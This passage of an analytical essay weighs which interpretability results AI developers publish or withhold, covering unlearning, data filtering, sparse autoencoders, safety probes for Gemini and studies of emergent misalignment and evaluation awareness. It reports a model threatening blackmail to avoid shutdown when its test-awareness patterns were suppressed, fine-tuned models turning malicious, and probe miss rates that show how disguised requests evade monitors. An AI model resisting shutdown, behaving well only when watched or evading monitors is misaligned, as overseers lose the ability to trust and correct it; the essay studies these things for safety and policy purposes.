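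They also tried to restore the removed subjects by further training, but used only about half a million tokens, a much weaker attack than the one on the Wikipedia models. Anthropic, where two of the paper's contributors work, says it has not applied the method to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of the most capable models. It also says some dangerous skills may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

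The same idea is being extended from knowledge to behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a version for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than from text alone. The model has two sets of added weights, one to keep and one to discard. When the training process detects unintended behaviour, it updates only the set to be discarded, and doubles that update to keep the overall pressure to learn the same.

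With all these methods, the developer knows the location exactly because it chose it, but the location is of little use to a thief. In the complete version of the Wikipedia model, the biology weights are switched on, so a thief can just ask about biology. In the modular design, the modules are visible in the weights, and four modules give only 2⁴ = 16 combinations to try. If the thief gets a version from which the developer has deleted the sensitive weights, there is nothing at that location to recover. Keeping the complete version away from thieves therefore matters far more to the developer than keeping the modules' location secret.

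### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous texts before training, so that the model never learns their contents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In another, they used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

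The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. On questions about the filtered material, they did no better than chance when they had no list of options to compare. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed.

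Filtering has a different weakness, since an attacker can supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant passage, it could use the information much as an unfiltered one could. A second defence, which scrambles the model's activations on dangerous topics, helped, but none of their defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages. An attacker who can find the right documents has less need for a model that has memorised them, though such a model would still save the attacker from searching.

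Other results also favour filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much computing power as unfiltered ones to reach a given level on medical text. They used sparse autoencoders to label the tokens, so an interpretability method helped to keep out knowledge that someone could otherwise have located in the model.

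### Who could use a location

Many models in use today have had no such treatment, and for them the location of dangerous knowledge is a real finding. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge whether publishing such a finding helps attackers more than defenders. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, for instance by discovering it themselves, and whether they can apply it. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The benefit to defenders depends largely on whether a fix exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

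Knowing which layer stores dangerous information is no use to someone who can only send text to a closed model and read the replies. A rival developer would still have to search its own model for where it stores that information. If the developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge from its next model, a description of gradient routing or data filtering, both of which are published, would help far more.

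Only an outsider who has the weights, either because the developer released them or because the outsider stole them, could act on the location directly. But they don't need the location to get at the knowledge, since a complete model can answer questions about viruses without being told which layers to use. The obstacle is usually the model's training to refuse. Researchers have already used findings about models' internals to weaken such safeguards in open-weight models, and O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training can undo most existing ones. A finding about where a model represents refusal is therefore more sensitive than one about where it stores virology.

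The location of the knowledge itself is more useful to defenders. An outside auditor could use it to check whether unlearning has removed a subject or only suppressed it. But the developer, who is best placed to fix the model, can find the location without help. After the GPT-J experiments, it also isn't safe to assume that knowing the location makes erasure easier.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain that disclosing software flaws usually helps defenders, because programmers can often fix a flaw in weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. The developer of a closed model can likewise change the version that everyone uses, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publishing a finding that helps attackers is therefore riskier for open-weight models. Secrecy also achieves least for these models, because anyone can repeat the search.

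Marius Hobbhahn wrote in a post that very general interpretability methods have a clearer "defender's advantage" than a detailed understanding of one phenomenon. This is consistent with sharing methods while withholding findings, but his concern was that the detailed understanding might help people build more capable models. Knowing which layer of a model stores information about virology is very unlikely to help them do that.

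### What rediscovery costs

How much secrecy achieves against someone who has the weights depends on the price of finding the same thing again. Let V be what a finding is worth to an attacker and C what it would cost to rediscover. If the developer withholds the finding, the attacker can either pay C or go without and lose V, so secrecy costs the attacker at most the smaller of the two:

cost imposed by secrecy ≤ min(C, V).

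For causal tracing, C is very small. A sentence of ten tokens in a model with 28 layers has 280 activations to restore. With the clean and corrupted runs, that makes 282 runs. As a rule of thumb, running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so tracing one fact in GPT-J takes about

2 × (6 × 10⁹) × 10 × 282 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹³ operations.

A single data-centre chip can do more than that in a second. Real runs are slower, and researchers repeat them with different noise and many different facts. Even so, the computing for a model a hundred times larger would cost little compared with stealing the weights. A competent team would lose a few days at most, so RAND's argument that a delay of a few months can be important hardly applies here.

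Other findings are harder to reproduce. Withholding a finished sparse autoencoder for a very large model could delay a small group considerably, since the group would have to train and label its own. C also includes the effort of having the idea, because an attacker may never look for a weakness that nobody has mentioned, even if they could find it quickly once they knew to look.

Withholding findings therefore protects better against members of the public than against the rival state its advocates have in mind. The people in the Goldilocks zone are mostly amateurs who can download a model and run someone else's program but could not design the search themselves. China's leading laboratories can do the search, so withholding a location from them achieves very little if they have the weights, and they cannot use the location without the weights. Shevlane and Dafoe note that basic results are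 harder for people with few skills to use than code, trained networks or finished tools. A private exchange between scientists in the two countries would keep the findings from amateurs unless one side published what it received.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to follow. Under this test, they would still consider the chance that attackers will find the information themselves, but not the chance that a less careful colleague will publish it.

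### Findings worth withholding

Revealing where a model stores a fact is mostly harmless, but some other findings are harmful to reveal. These are findings that people can use without the model's weights, or that they could not rediscover just by having the weights.

Details of a deployed monitor are the clearest case. Some developers run probes on their models' activations to catch dangerous requests. The probe and its alarm threshold are stored separately from the model's weights, so someone who stole the weights would not automatically learn either. But an ordinary user who learned what the monitor responds to might be able to avoid it. Shevlane and Dafoe make the general point that knowing how a detection system works can help an attacker evade it. They also cite the legal scholar Peter Swire's observation that armies have no reason to publish the location of their land mines, since they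 have little to learn from outsiders. A developer can learn about its monitor from outsiders, but it can get most of that benefit by letting a few trusted testers attack it.

An unfixed weakness that several models share is also worth withholding, at least for a time. Someone could find it in an open-weight model and use it against a closed one without having the closed model's weights. How often weaknesses carry over depends on how similar the models are inside. Software developers handle such cases by warning the maker first and the public later, but that works only if the maker can fix the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who published a weakness in master-key systems in 2003. Anyone with the key to one door could work out the key to the whole building, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A flaw that comes from how developers train their models may be just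 as expensive to repair. The affected developers still need to know about it, including those in the rival country, so a rule against sharing any model-specific finding would block one of the most useful warnings either side could give.

Findings can also reveal something about training data. The features of a sparse autoencoder might show that a developer used a particular private archive or government documents, and the subjects missing from a model suggest what the developer filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that several leading developers mention filtering dangerous material, but none gives precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Someone with the weights can recover some of this information by questioning the model, though not reliably. The harm would also be different, because the findings would expose a source or a trade secret and might not change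 how anyone could misuse the model.

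## What AI developers publish and what they hold back

AI developers already decide, paper by paper, how much of an interpretability result to release. The rivals they have in mind are mostly other companies. No agreement governs these decisions, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba follow much the same practice. They publish methods, including ones they have used on closed models, but release artefacts only for open-weight models. They are less consistent about publishing findings from closed models.

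### Features without directions

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. They published the training objective, the strength of the sparsity penalty and how the best number of features grows with the computing budget. Another developer could apply the same method to its own model.

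They also described dozens of features, each with an ID. Feature 34M/25499719 responds to text about biological weapons, and 1M/570621 to insecure code. When the researchers set the insecure-code feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a program that copied a string into a space one byte too small for it. When they set a feature for scam emails to ten times its highest value, Claude wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

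These are model-specific findings about dangerous subjects, but a reader can do almost nothing with them. Each ID is a position in a file that Anthropic has not released. Even someone who stole Claude 3 Sonnet could not look up feature 25,499,719, and if they trained their own autoencoder, its features would be in a different order. They would probably find a feature for biological weapons, but they could have predicted that without the paper. Templeton and colleagues write that nobody should be surprised that such features exist, given what models are trained on.

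Anthropic also left out the model's size, simplified the way the paper shows text split into tokens, and removed the units from some graphs. Templeton and colleagues explain these omissions by saying that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They do not say what the units would have revealed, but it is easy to see how a graph of computing costs could give away a model's dimensions. Let d be the width of the model's layers. An autoencoder with F features has about 2dF weights, because its encoder and decoder each hold d numbers per feature. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each activation vector, so training on T vectors costs about

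C ≈ 6 × 2dF × T = 12dFT.

Anyone who could read C, F and T off a graph could solve for d. The autoencoder file would reveal d more directly, as would anything else that contains the full direction.

The withheld files are valuable partly because producing them takes a lot of computing power. Templeton and colleagues think they found only a small fraction of the features in that one layer, and that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features overstates how many are in use, because about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves about 12 million.

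OpenAI made a similar choice in June 2024, when Leo Gao and colleagues published their work on the 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4. They released their training code and a website of example features, but the only autoencoders they offered for download were for GPT-2, a small 2019 model whose weights were already public.

### Artefacts for open models

Google DeepMind released autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models because, according to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), training them for every layer of a model costs too much for most researchers outside industry. The release covered every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion weights and some layers of the 27-billion version. Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025 for the Gemma 3 family. Anyone can download Gemma and train an autoencoder on it, so these releases saved researchers money more than they revealed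 secret information.

Alibaba has done the same for its own open-weight models. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the company's Qwen team released autoencoders for every layer of seven models, in 14 groups. Counted by layer, that comes to 544 autoencoders. The release covers none of Alibaba's closed models, such as Qwen3-Max.

The Qwen team also names features by number, but a reader can download the relevant file, find a feature's direction and repeat the team's experiments. Feature 6159 was highly active when a model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. Activating feature 36398 made a model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style.

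Alibaba built these autoencoders partly with OpenAI's methods. Instead of penalising the use of many features, Gao and colleagues had kept only the k largest entries of the encoder's output and set the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W(h − b)),

where W is the encoder's weight matrix and b is a constant offset. The Qwen team uses a rule of the same kind, with k set at 50 or 100. It also credits Gao and colleagues for an extra term in the training objective, weighted at 1/32, which reduces the number of features that never become active. The team reports that almost none of its autoencoders have many such features. They are far smaller than Anthropic's largest, which makes the problem easier, but the recipe evidently worked. A Chinese company thus benefited from a method that an American one had developed partly on a closed model, without learning where GPT-4 represents anything.

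The Qwen team then used the autoencoders to improve its models, not only to inspect them. It penalised language-specific features during training to stop models from mixing languages, and it amplified features linked to repetition to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning. RAND's worry about spillovers applies here, though fixing repetition is very different from developing the more efficient designs that RAND had in mind.

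Chinese researchers have also built autoencoders for American models. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai trained Llama Scope, a set of autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on a public collection of text. By contrast, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training text of both of Google's Gemma Scope releases and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope as proprietary. Outside researchers therefore cannot reproduce those published autoencoders exactly, although they can train similar ones on other text.

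Releasing a sparse autoencoder's files lets outsiders test it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much of the variation in a model's activations released autoencoders failed to reproduce, testing 44 from Google, OpenAI and the Llama Scope team, and six from Alibaba. The researchers lacked one detail about Alibaba's autoencoders, because the Qwen team had excluded unusually large activations from training without specifying the exact cut-off. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can run such a test on the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, so readers have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how good they are.

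### Methods shown on other companies' models

A developer can also avoid revealing details of its own model by demonstrating a method on someone else's. Anthropic has done this with circuit tracing, which follows a model's computation step by step. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) using an 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied it to the commercial Claude 3.5 Haiku.

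They begin by training transcoders to stand in for the model's feed-forward blocks. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its own input it learns to predict a block's output from the block's input, using a small number of features at a time. For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature s pushes each later feature t:

effect of s on t = a_s × w_st,

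where a_s is how active s is and w_st is the strength of the connection between them on that prompt. The calculation yields a graph of the model's intermediate steps. In an example that Amodei gives, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and this combines with the feature for "capital" to produce "Austin".

Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools to the public in May 2025. Users can trace a model's circuits, share the graphs and change a feature's value to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The company demonstrated the tools on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. It also posted graphs it had not analysed, hoping others would.

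The software library *circuit-tracer* needs a model for which somebody has already trained transcoders. Without transcoders, a user with the method and the weights still cannot trace anything. Anthropic has released none for Claude, but free ones exist for several open models. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a set for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma, along with lessons on circuit tracing taught by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the start-up Goodfire. These organisations compete, and open models let them work together without any of them having to provide its own model.

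Two later projects by Anthropic researchers and their collaborators used only open-weight models for their main experiments. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for directions that correspond to character traits such as flattery or malice. They gave a language model a short description of each trait, had it write opposing instructions and test questions, and took the difference in means between the resulting answers. They ran this procedure on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied 275 characters that models from Google, Alibaba and Meta can play, and found a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual assistant role.

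American researchers published a way to find the direction for malice in a model made by Alibaba, a Chinese company. That direction is a finding about a particular model from a rival country, but Alibaba had already released the weights needed to calculate it.

### Probes for Gemini

Google has been more open about a safeguard for a closed model than the previous section's land-mine argument would suggest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., January 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google drew on the results for probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. Four of the paper's seven contributors also worked on the original Gemma Scope, so different attitudes to openness probably don't explain the difference between the two releases.

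The paper includes nearly everything another developer would need to build such a probe. The probe takes activations from the model's middle layer, passes them through a small network two layers deep and 100 units wide, and computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens. The prompt's score is the highest of these averages. The paper also gives the learning rate and the make-up of the training set, which had only 3,175 prompts.

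Google did not offer the trained probe or that training set's 1,928 short attack prompts, which security experts helped write and label. It published the rule for setting the alarm threshold but not the threshold itself. The rule gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, so some attacks will get through in exchange for fewer false alarms for legitimate users.

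Google also published the probe's failure rates. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed about 9% of short attack prompts and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation. This version missed 42% of attacks when another model rewrote them as stories. An attacker could use these figures to choose an approach, although people who try to get past safeguards have known for years that disguising a request often works. Other developers can learn from the figures not to rely on such a probe alone. Kramár and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests, this produced fewer errors than using the language model for every case, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

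### System cards

In a system card, a developer describes the tests it ran on a model before release. Like the Gemini paper, a system card concerns a product that people are using, but its purpose is to account for that product rather than to teach a method. Kramár and colleagues cite these cards as evidence that leading developers now routinely run separate monitors alongside their models, though a developer can disclose that a monitor exists without disclosing what it responds to.

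Anthropic's cards go further into models' internals. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes cases from training in which the model worked out the right answer to a maths problem but kept writing down a wrong one that the training process had rewarded. Anthropic's researchers found that features they associate with panic and anxiety were active in some of these cases. The card includes what the researchers think the features represent, but no direction for finding them. Cards sometimes also report a feature's effects, as with Anthropic's work on whether models recognise that they are being tested.

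Companies decide how much to say about a model's internals in its system card. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI estimated how often the model was deceptive by examining its written reasoning, which doesn't require knowledge of its activations. Amodei wants a law that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thinks it is too early to require the tests themselves. Under such a law, companies would have to disclose their methods but could decide how much to say about the results.

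### Who released what

The table covers the main releases. "Recomputable" means that anyone with the model's weights can produce the artefact by following the published procedure.

| Work | Model studied | Method released | Artefact released | Finding released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet (closed) | Training objective and settings | None | Labelled features and their effects, without directions |
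| OpenAI's autoencoders | GPT-4 (closed), GPT-2 (open) | Training recipe and code | Autoencoders for GPT-2 only | Examples of features in both |
| Circuit tracing | Anthropic's models (closed), Gemma and Llama (open) | Procedure and code | Transcoders for open models only | Graphs for selected prompts |
| Persona vectors | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B (open) | Procedure and code | Recomputable | Directions for character traits |
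| Assistant Axis | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B (open) | Procedure and code | Recomputable | Direction for the assistant role |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 family (open) | Training procedure | Autoencoders and transcoders | Features that users can look up |
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash (closed) | Probe designs and settings | None | Error rates by type of attack |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen models (open) | Training recipe | 14 groups of autoencoders | Numbered features that users can look up |

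### A file that is both a tool and a finding

A sparse autoencoder is hard to classify because each of its features has two uses. Its encoder computes how active feature i is from an activation vector h:

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ).

Each row of a sparse autoencoder's encoder is a probe with a built-in threshold, and the matching column of the decoder is a steering direction. Researchers use the file of weights as a tool, but everything in it describes one model.

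A developer can release only the features' labels, which show what concepts the researchers found. Adding the texts on which each feature is most active makes the labels easier to check, but it also shows what kind of text the developer used. Many of the examples that Templeton and colleagues print look like film subtitles and comments from a technology forum, and the researchers say the text they used resembles parts of the data Anthropic used to train Claude.

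Templeton and colleagues also looked for features that lie close together, judging closeness by the angle between their directions. If a developer published all such similarities, it would be releasing the matrix

G = DᵀD,

where D is the decoder with every column scaled to length 1. Rotating all the directions together by a matrix Q leaves G unchanged, because (QD)ᵀ(QD) = DᵀQᵀQD = DᵀD. Nobody could therefore recover the coordinates from G alone, and nobody could use G to steer the model. But with more features than dimensions, the rank of G will normally equal d, the width of the model. A table that contains no coordinates can still reveal something the company wanted to hide.

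Papers about methods are also hard to separate from findings, because readers want evidence that the method works. Templeton and colleagues set out to test whether their training objective could find meaningful features in a commercial model. Publishing the objective alone would not have answered that question, so they had to reveal some of the features.

Demonstrating the method on an open model avoids this, but it can mislead. Kramár and colleagues tested their probe designs on Gemma 2 9B as well as Gemini, using public datasets on subjects such as truthfulness, ethics and news. On Gemma, an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did as well as any other design. On Gemini, the same design, trained only on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long ones. The public datasets contained no such change in length. A developer who read only the Gemma results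 might have chosen a design that fails in use.

Google's warning about long prompts is a finding from a closed model, but it doesn't reveal where Gemini represents cyber-attacks, and every company that runs probes could use it. A rule that let developers publish error rates but withhold the trained probe would keep most of that benefit. The rule would have to treat error rates differently from ordinary model-specific findings, even though they describe how one monitor performs on one named model.

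### Stated reasons and likely ones

Developers explain why they release artefacts more readily than why they withhold them. Google wants to spare other researchers the cost, and the Qwen team wants outside researchers to study its models and find new uses for the autoencoders. Anthropic cites safety and competition to explain why Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary and why the paper omits its size, but does not specifically mention the autoencoders. It is reasonable to infer that the same considerations apply to them, since the files would reveal the model's width, but Anthropic may also have thought that few people could use an autoencoder without the model it belongs to.

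Developers withhold some material for reasons unrelated to security. Templeton and colleagues showed example texts for their biological-weapons feature but left out those for a general harmful-content feature, which plays a part in Claude's refusals, because the texts were unpleasant.

Google most likely withheld the trained probe because attackers could practise against it. They would need Gemini's activations, which the public cannot get, so the immediate risk is small, but it would grow if someone stole the weights. The attack prompts are probably more sensitive, because people can read them without access to any model.

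Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers will pay for a model that can explain its decisions. A company with that aim has a reason to withhold its best methods as well as its findings, and outsiders cannot tell how much it has withheld. Published papers include only the methods companies were willing to share, so they probably make the industry look more open about methods than it is.

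## Findings from closed models that were reproduced on open ones

Anthropic and OpenAI publish findings about closed models without the directions behind them, so outsiders cannot use the findings on those models. The main objection to sharing methods while withholding findings is that outsiders can instead apply the published method to a model from Meta or Alibaba and make much the same discovery there. If that is right, a state that shares its methods has more or less shared its findings too.

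Several findings from closed models now have counterparts from open-weight models. Comparing each pair shows how long outsiders took to reproduce the finding and how much of it they reproduced.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service, so the researchers could cause the effect without the weights, but they could not examine GPT-4o's internal workings to explain it.

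Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance causes emergent misalignment, as fine-tuning on bad code does. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong answers about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who wanted money quickly rob a bank.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and calculated the change in each feature's average activity:

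Δᵢ = (mean of zᵢ after fine-tuning) − (mean of zᵢ before).

The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the original model with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled its misbehaviour. The strongest was one they called the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed the malice. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, sometimes before the model's answers showed any misalignment.

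A related finding on an open-weight model was published slightly before OpenAI's. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on different sets of bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the result as the models having nearly the same direction for misalignment. Removing a direction computed from one model reduced misbehaviour in others. Wang and colleagues cite this work in their own paper of June 2025. The two groups reached related results in the same month using different methods, and the group without access to a closed model did not copy its result from OpenAI.

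The two results are not identical, because a difference in means gives a direction that controls the behaviour but doesn't show what that direction represents. With the autoencoder, OpenAI could read the texts on which each feature was most active, and concluded from them that the model was taking on a character.

Outside researchers got a close match to that part 14 months later. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas (characters that users ask a model to play so that it will break its rules), sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time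 and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had guessed that the important representations form during the original training. Vetter and colleagues took this further by searching a million web documents from an open training corpus for text that activates the features, and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also supports the guess, by extracting the persona representation from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned to misbehave.

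None of this gives anyone the toxic-persona direction in GPT-4o. In open research, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) has come closest to giving a location. It traced misbehaviour separately in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found some of the same attention heads each time. Replacing the output of five heads in each version with the original model's output reduced misbehaviour more than replacing other heads in the same layers. But all three versions came from one model, so the result doesn't show where to look in a model with a different architecture.

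Emergent misalignment may also be an unusually easy case. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and worked on the Qwen study with Soligo and Turner, suspects that models represent it with a strong and obvious direction. He says so in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a set of responses Anthropic invited to one of its own papers.

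### Evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness if it represents internally that somebody is testing it. Developers worry about this because a model that behaves well only when it has this representation will pass their tests and may then misbehave in use.

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) described representations of this kind. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of them, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a clearer example. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never resorts to blackmail, but before it writes anything, its activations contain patterns for "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail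 some of the time.

Nanda is cautious about this result because switching off the pattern for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what a model writes early in an answer affects what it does later. He still expects part of the effect to be real, since the model had not blackmailed anyone even when it wrote nothing about being tested.

Here too, an open-weight study came first. In July 2025, Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes this as the first study of evaluation awareness to examine a model's internals. The finding that a large language model can carry a readable signal of being tested was therefore public almost three months before Anthropic's system card.

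They could not have learned from Llama whether Claude's good behaviour depends on that signal. That finding concerns one named model and includes no layer or direction that would help an attacker. It is also what a foreign government would most want to know before relying on an American company's test results. The general finding was available without Anthropic's help, but only Anthropic could supply the finding about Claude, and a state might have good reason to share it.

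Other researchers have used open models to study how evaluation awareness changes with size, which is difficult to do from outside with closed models because their developers rarely disclose how big they are. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion weights, from the Gemma, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama families. It argues that awareness follows a power law,

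A(N) = cN^α,

where N is the number of weights and c and α are constants, so that each doubling in size multiplies awareness by the same factor, 2^α. If this held for closed models, an outsider could estimate a closed model's awareness from its size alone.

The evidence for such a law is weaker than the number of models suggests. The researchers left out Qwen because its results were anomalous, and they connect the anomaly with reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. They may be right, but a law that holds only when one of the most widely used open families is excluded is a poor basis for predictions about Claude or GPT. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* shows that even within a family, the depth at which models represent evaluation awareness changes with size, so someone who found the right layer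 in a small model would have to search again in a large one.

### The J-space

In both cases, outsiders had started before the company published. The paper Nanda was commenting on is a better test, because Anthropic published a new method and a new finding together. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for whatever Claude could put into words, whether or not it did.

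Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose someone changes the activation vector h at layer ℓ very slightly. The activation at the last layer will change too, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian records how much each final coordinate moves for each coordinate of h. The researchers averaged this table over many prompts and positions to get a matrix J_ℓ. They could then read any activation as a list of words:

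lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

J_ℓ carries the activation forward to the last layer, norm rescales it, W_U scores each token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging removes effects specific to one context, leaving the words that this activation makes the model more likely to output later.

Anthropic calls the patterns the lens picks out the J-space. They account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and hold a few dozen concepts at a time, but much of the model's reasoning depends on them. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the spider without writing the word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and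 currency. Without its J-space, Claude still wrote fluently but could do almost no multi-step reasoning. Anthropic compares the J-space to the workspace in a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes conscious by entering a small workspace that many parts of the brain can read.

The reproduction came out together with the paper, because Anthropic had sent Nanda a draft. He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. He reports that the core claims held, though the individual experiments went unevenly:

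- Changing a pattern changed what Qwen said it was thinking of, but only weakly.
- Telling Qwen to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect on its J-space.
- The layers fell into bands, as in Claude, but with less distinct borders.
- Tests on several languages and on misspelled words succeeded.
- Tests on planning a rhyme and on arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks that his team's mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain this.

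The test that resembles the spider example was the most instructive failure. In some of Claude's layers, changing the intermediate concept works better than directly changing the answer, which is the evidence that Claude uses the concept to compute the answer. Replacing the intermediate concept also changed Qwen's answer, but directly replacing the pattern for the answer worked better in every layer. Checking only whether the answer changed would have missed this difference. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

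The reproduction took little computation. Computing J_ℓ takes about n × d backward passes (calculations of how an output depends on the activations before it), where n is the number of prompts and d is the width of the model. For a model 5,000 wide, Anthropic's 1,000 prompts would require five million passes, and the 25 that Nanda used would require 125,000. Anthropic's checks suggest that ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand. Nanda's team also made a rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights in about an hour on eight high-end chips. An AI coding agent with access to the paper carried out the reproduction fairly well, though Nanda recommends checking such an agent's work.

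The team also found something in Qwen that Anthropic had not reported. The J-lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. Tokens meaning "what does this mean" became active when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and lines of verse whose genre was unclear. When the researchers steered against these tokens, Qwen missed the joke more often. Nanda calls these results preliminary, but he suspects that English-language models have similar patterns that the lens cannot detect. If he is right, the study of a Chinese open-weight model has revealed something about Claude that Anthropic's own tool did not detect.

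*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) later looked for a workspace in nine models that process images as well as text, three each from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families. In all nine, the word that the model was about to produce became readable mainly within the estimated workspace layers. But the workspace had a distinct beginning only in Qwen and DeepSeek. In Gemma, the directions for words stayed similar through much more of the model. The general finding seems to hold for several developers' models, although the layout varies.

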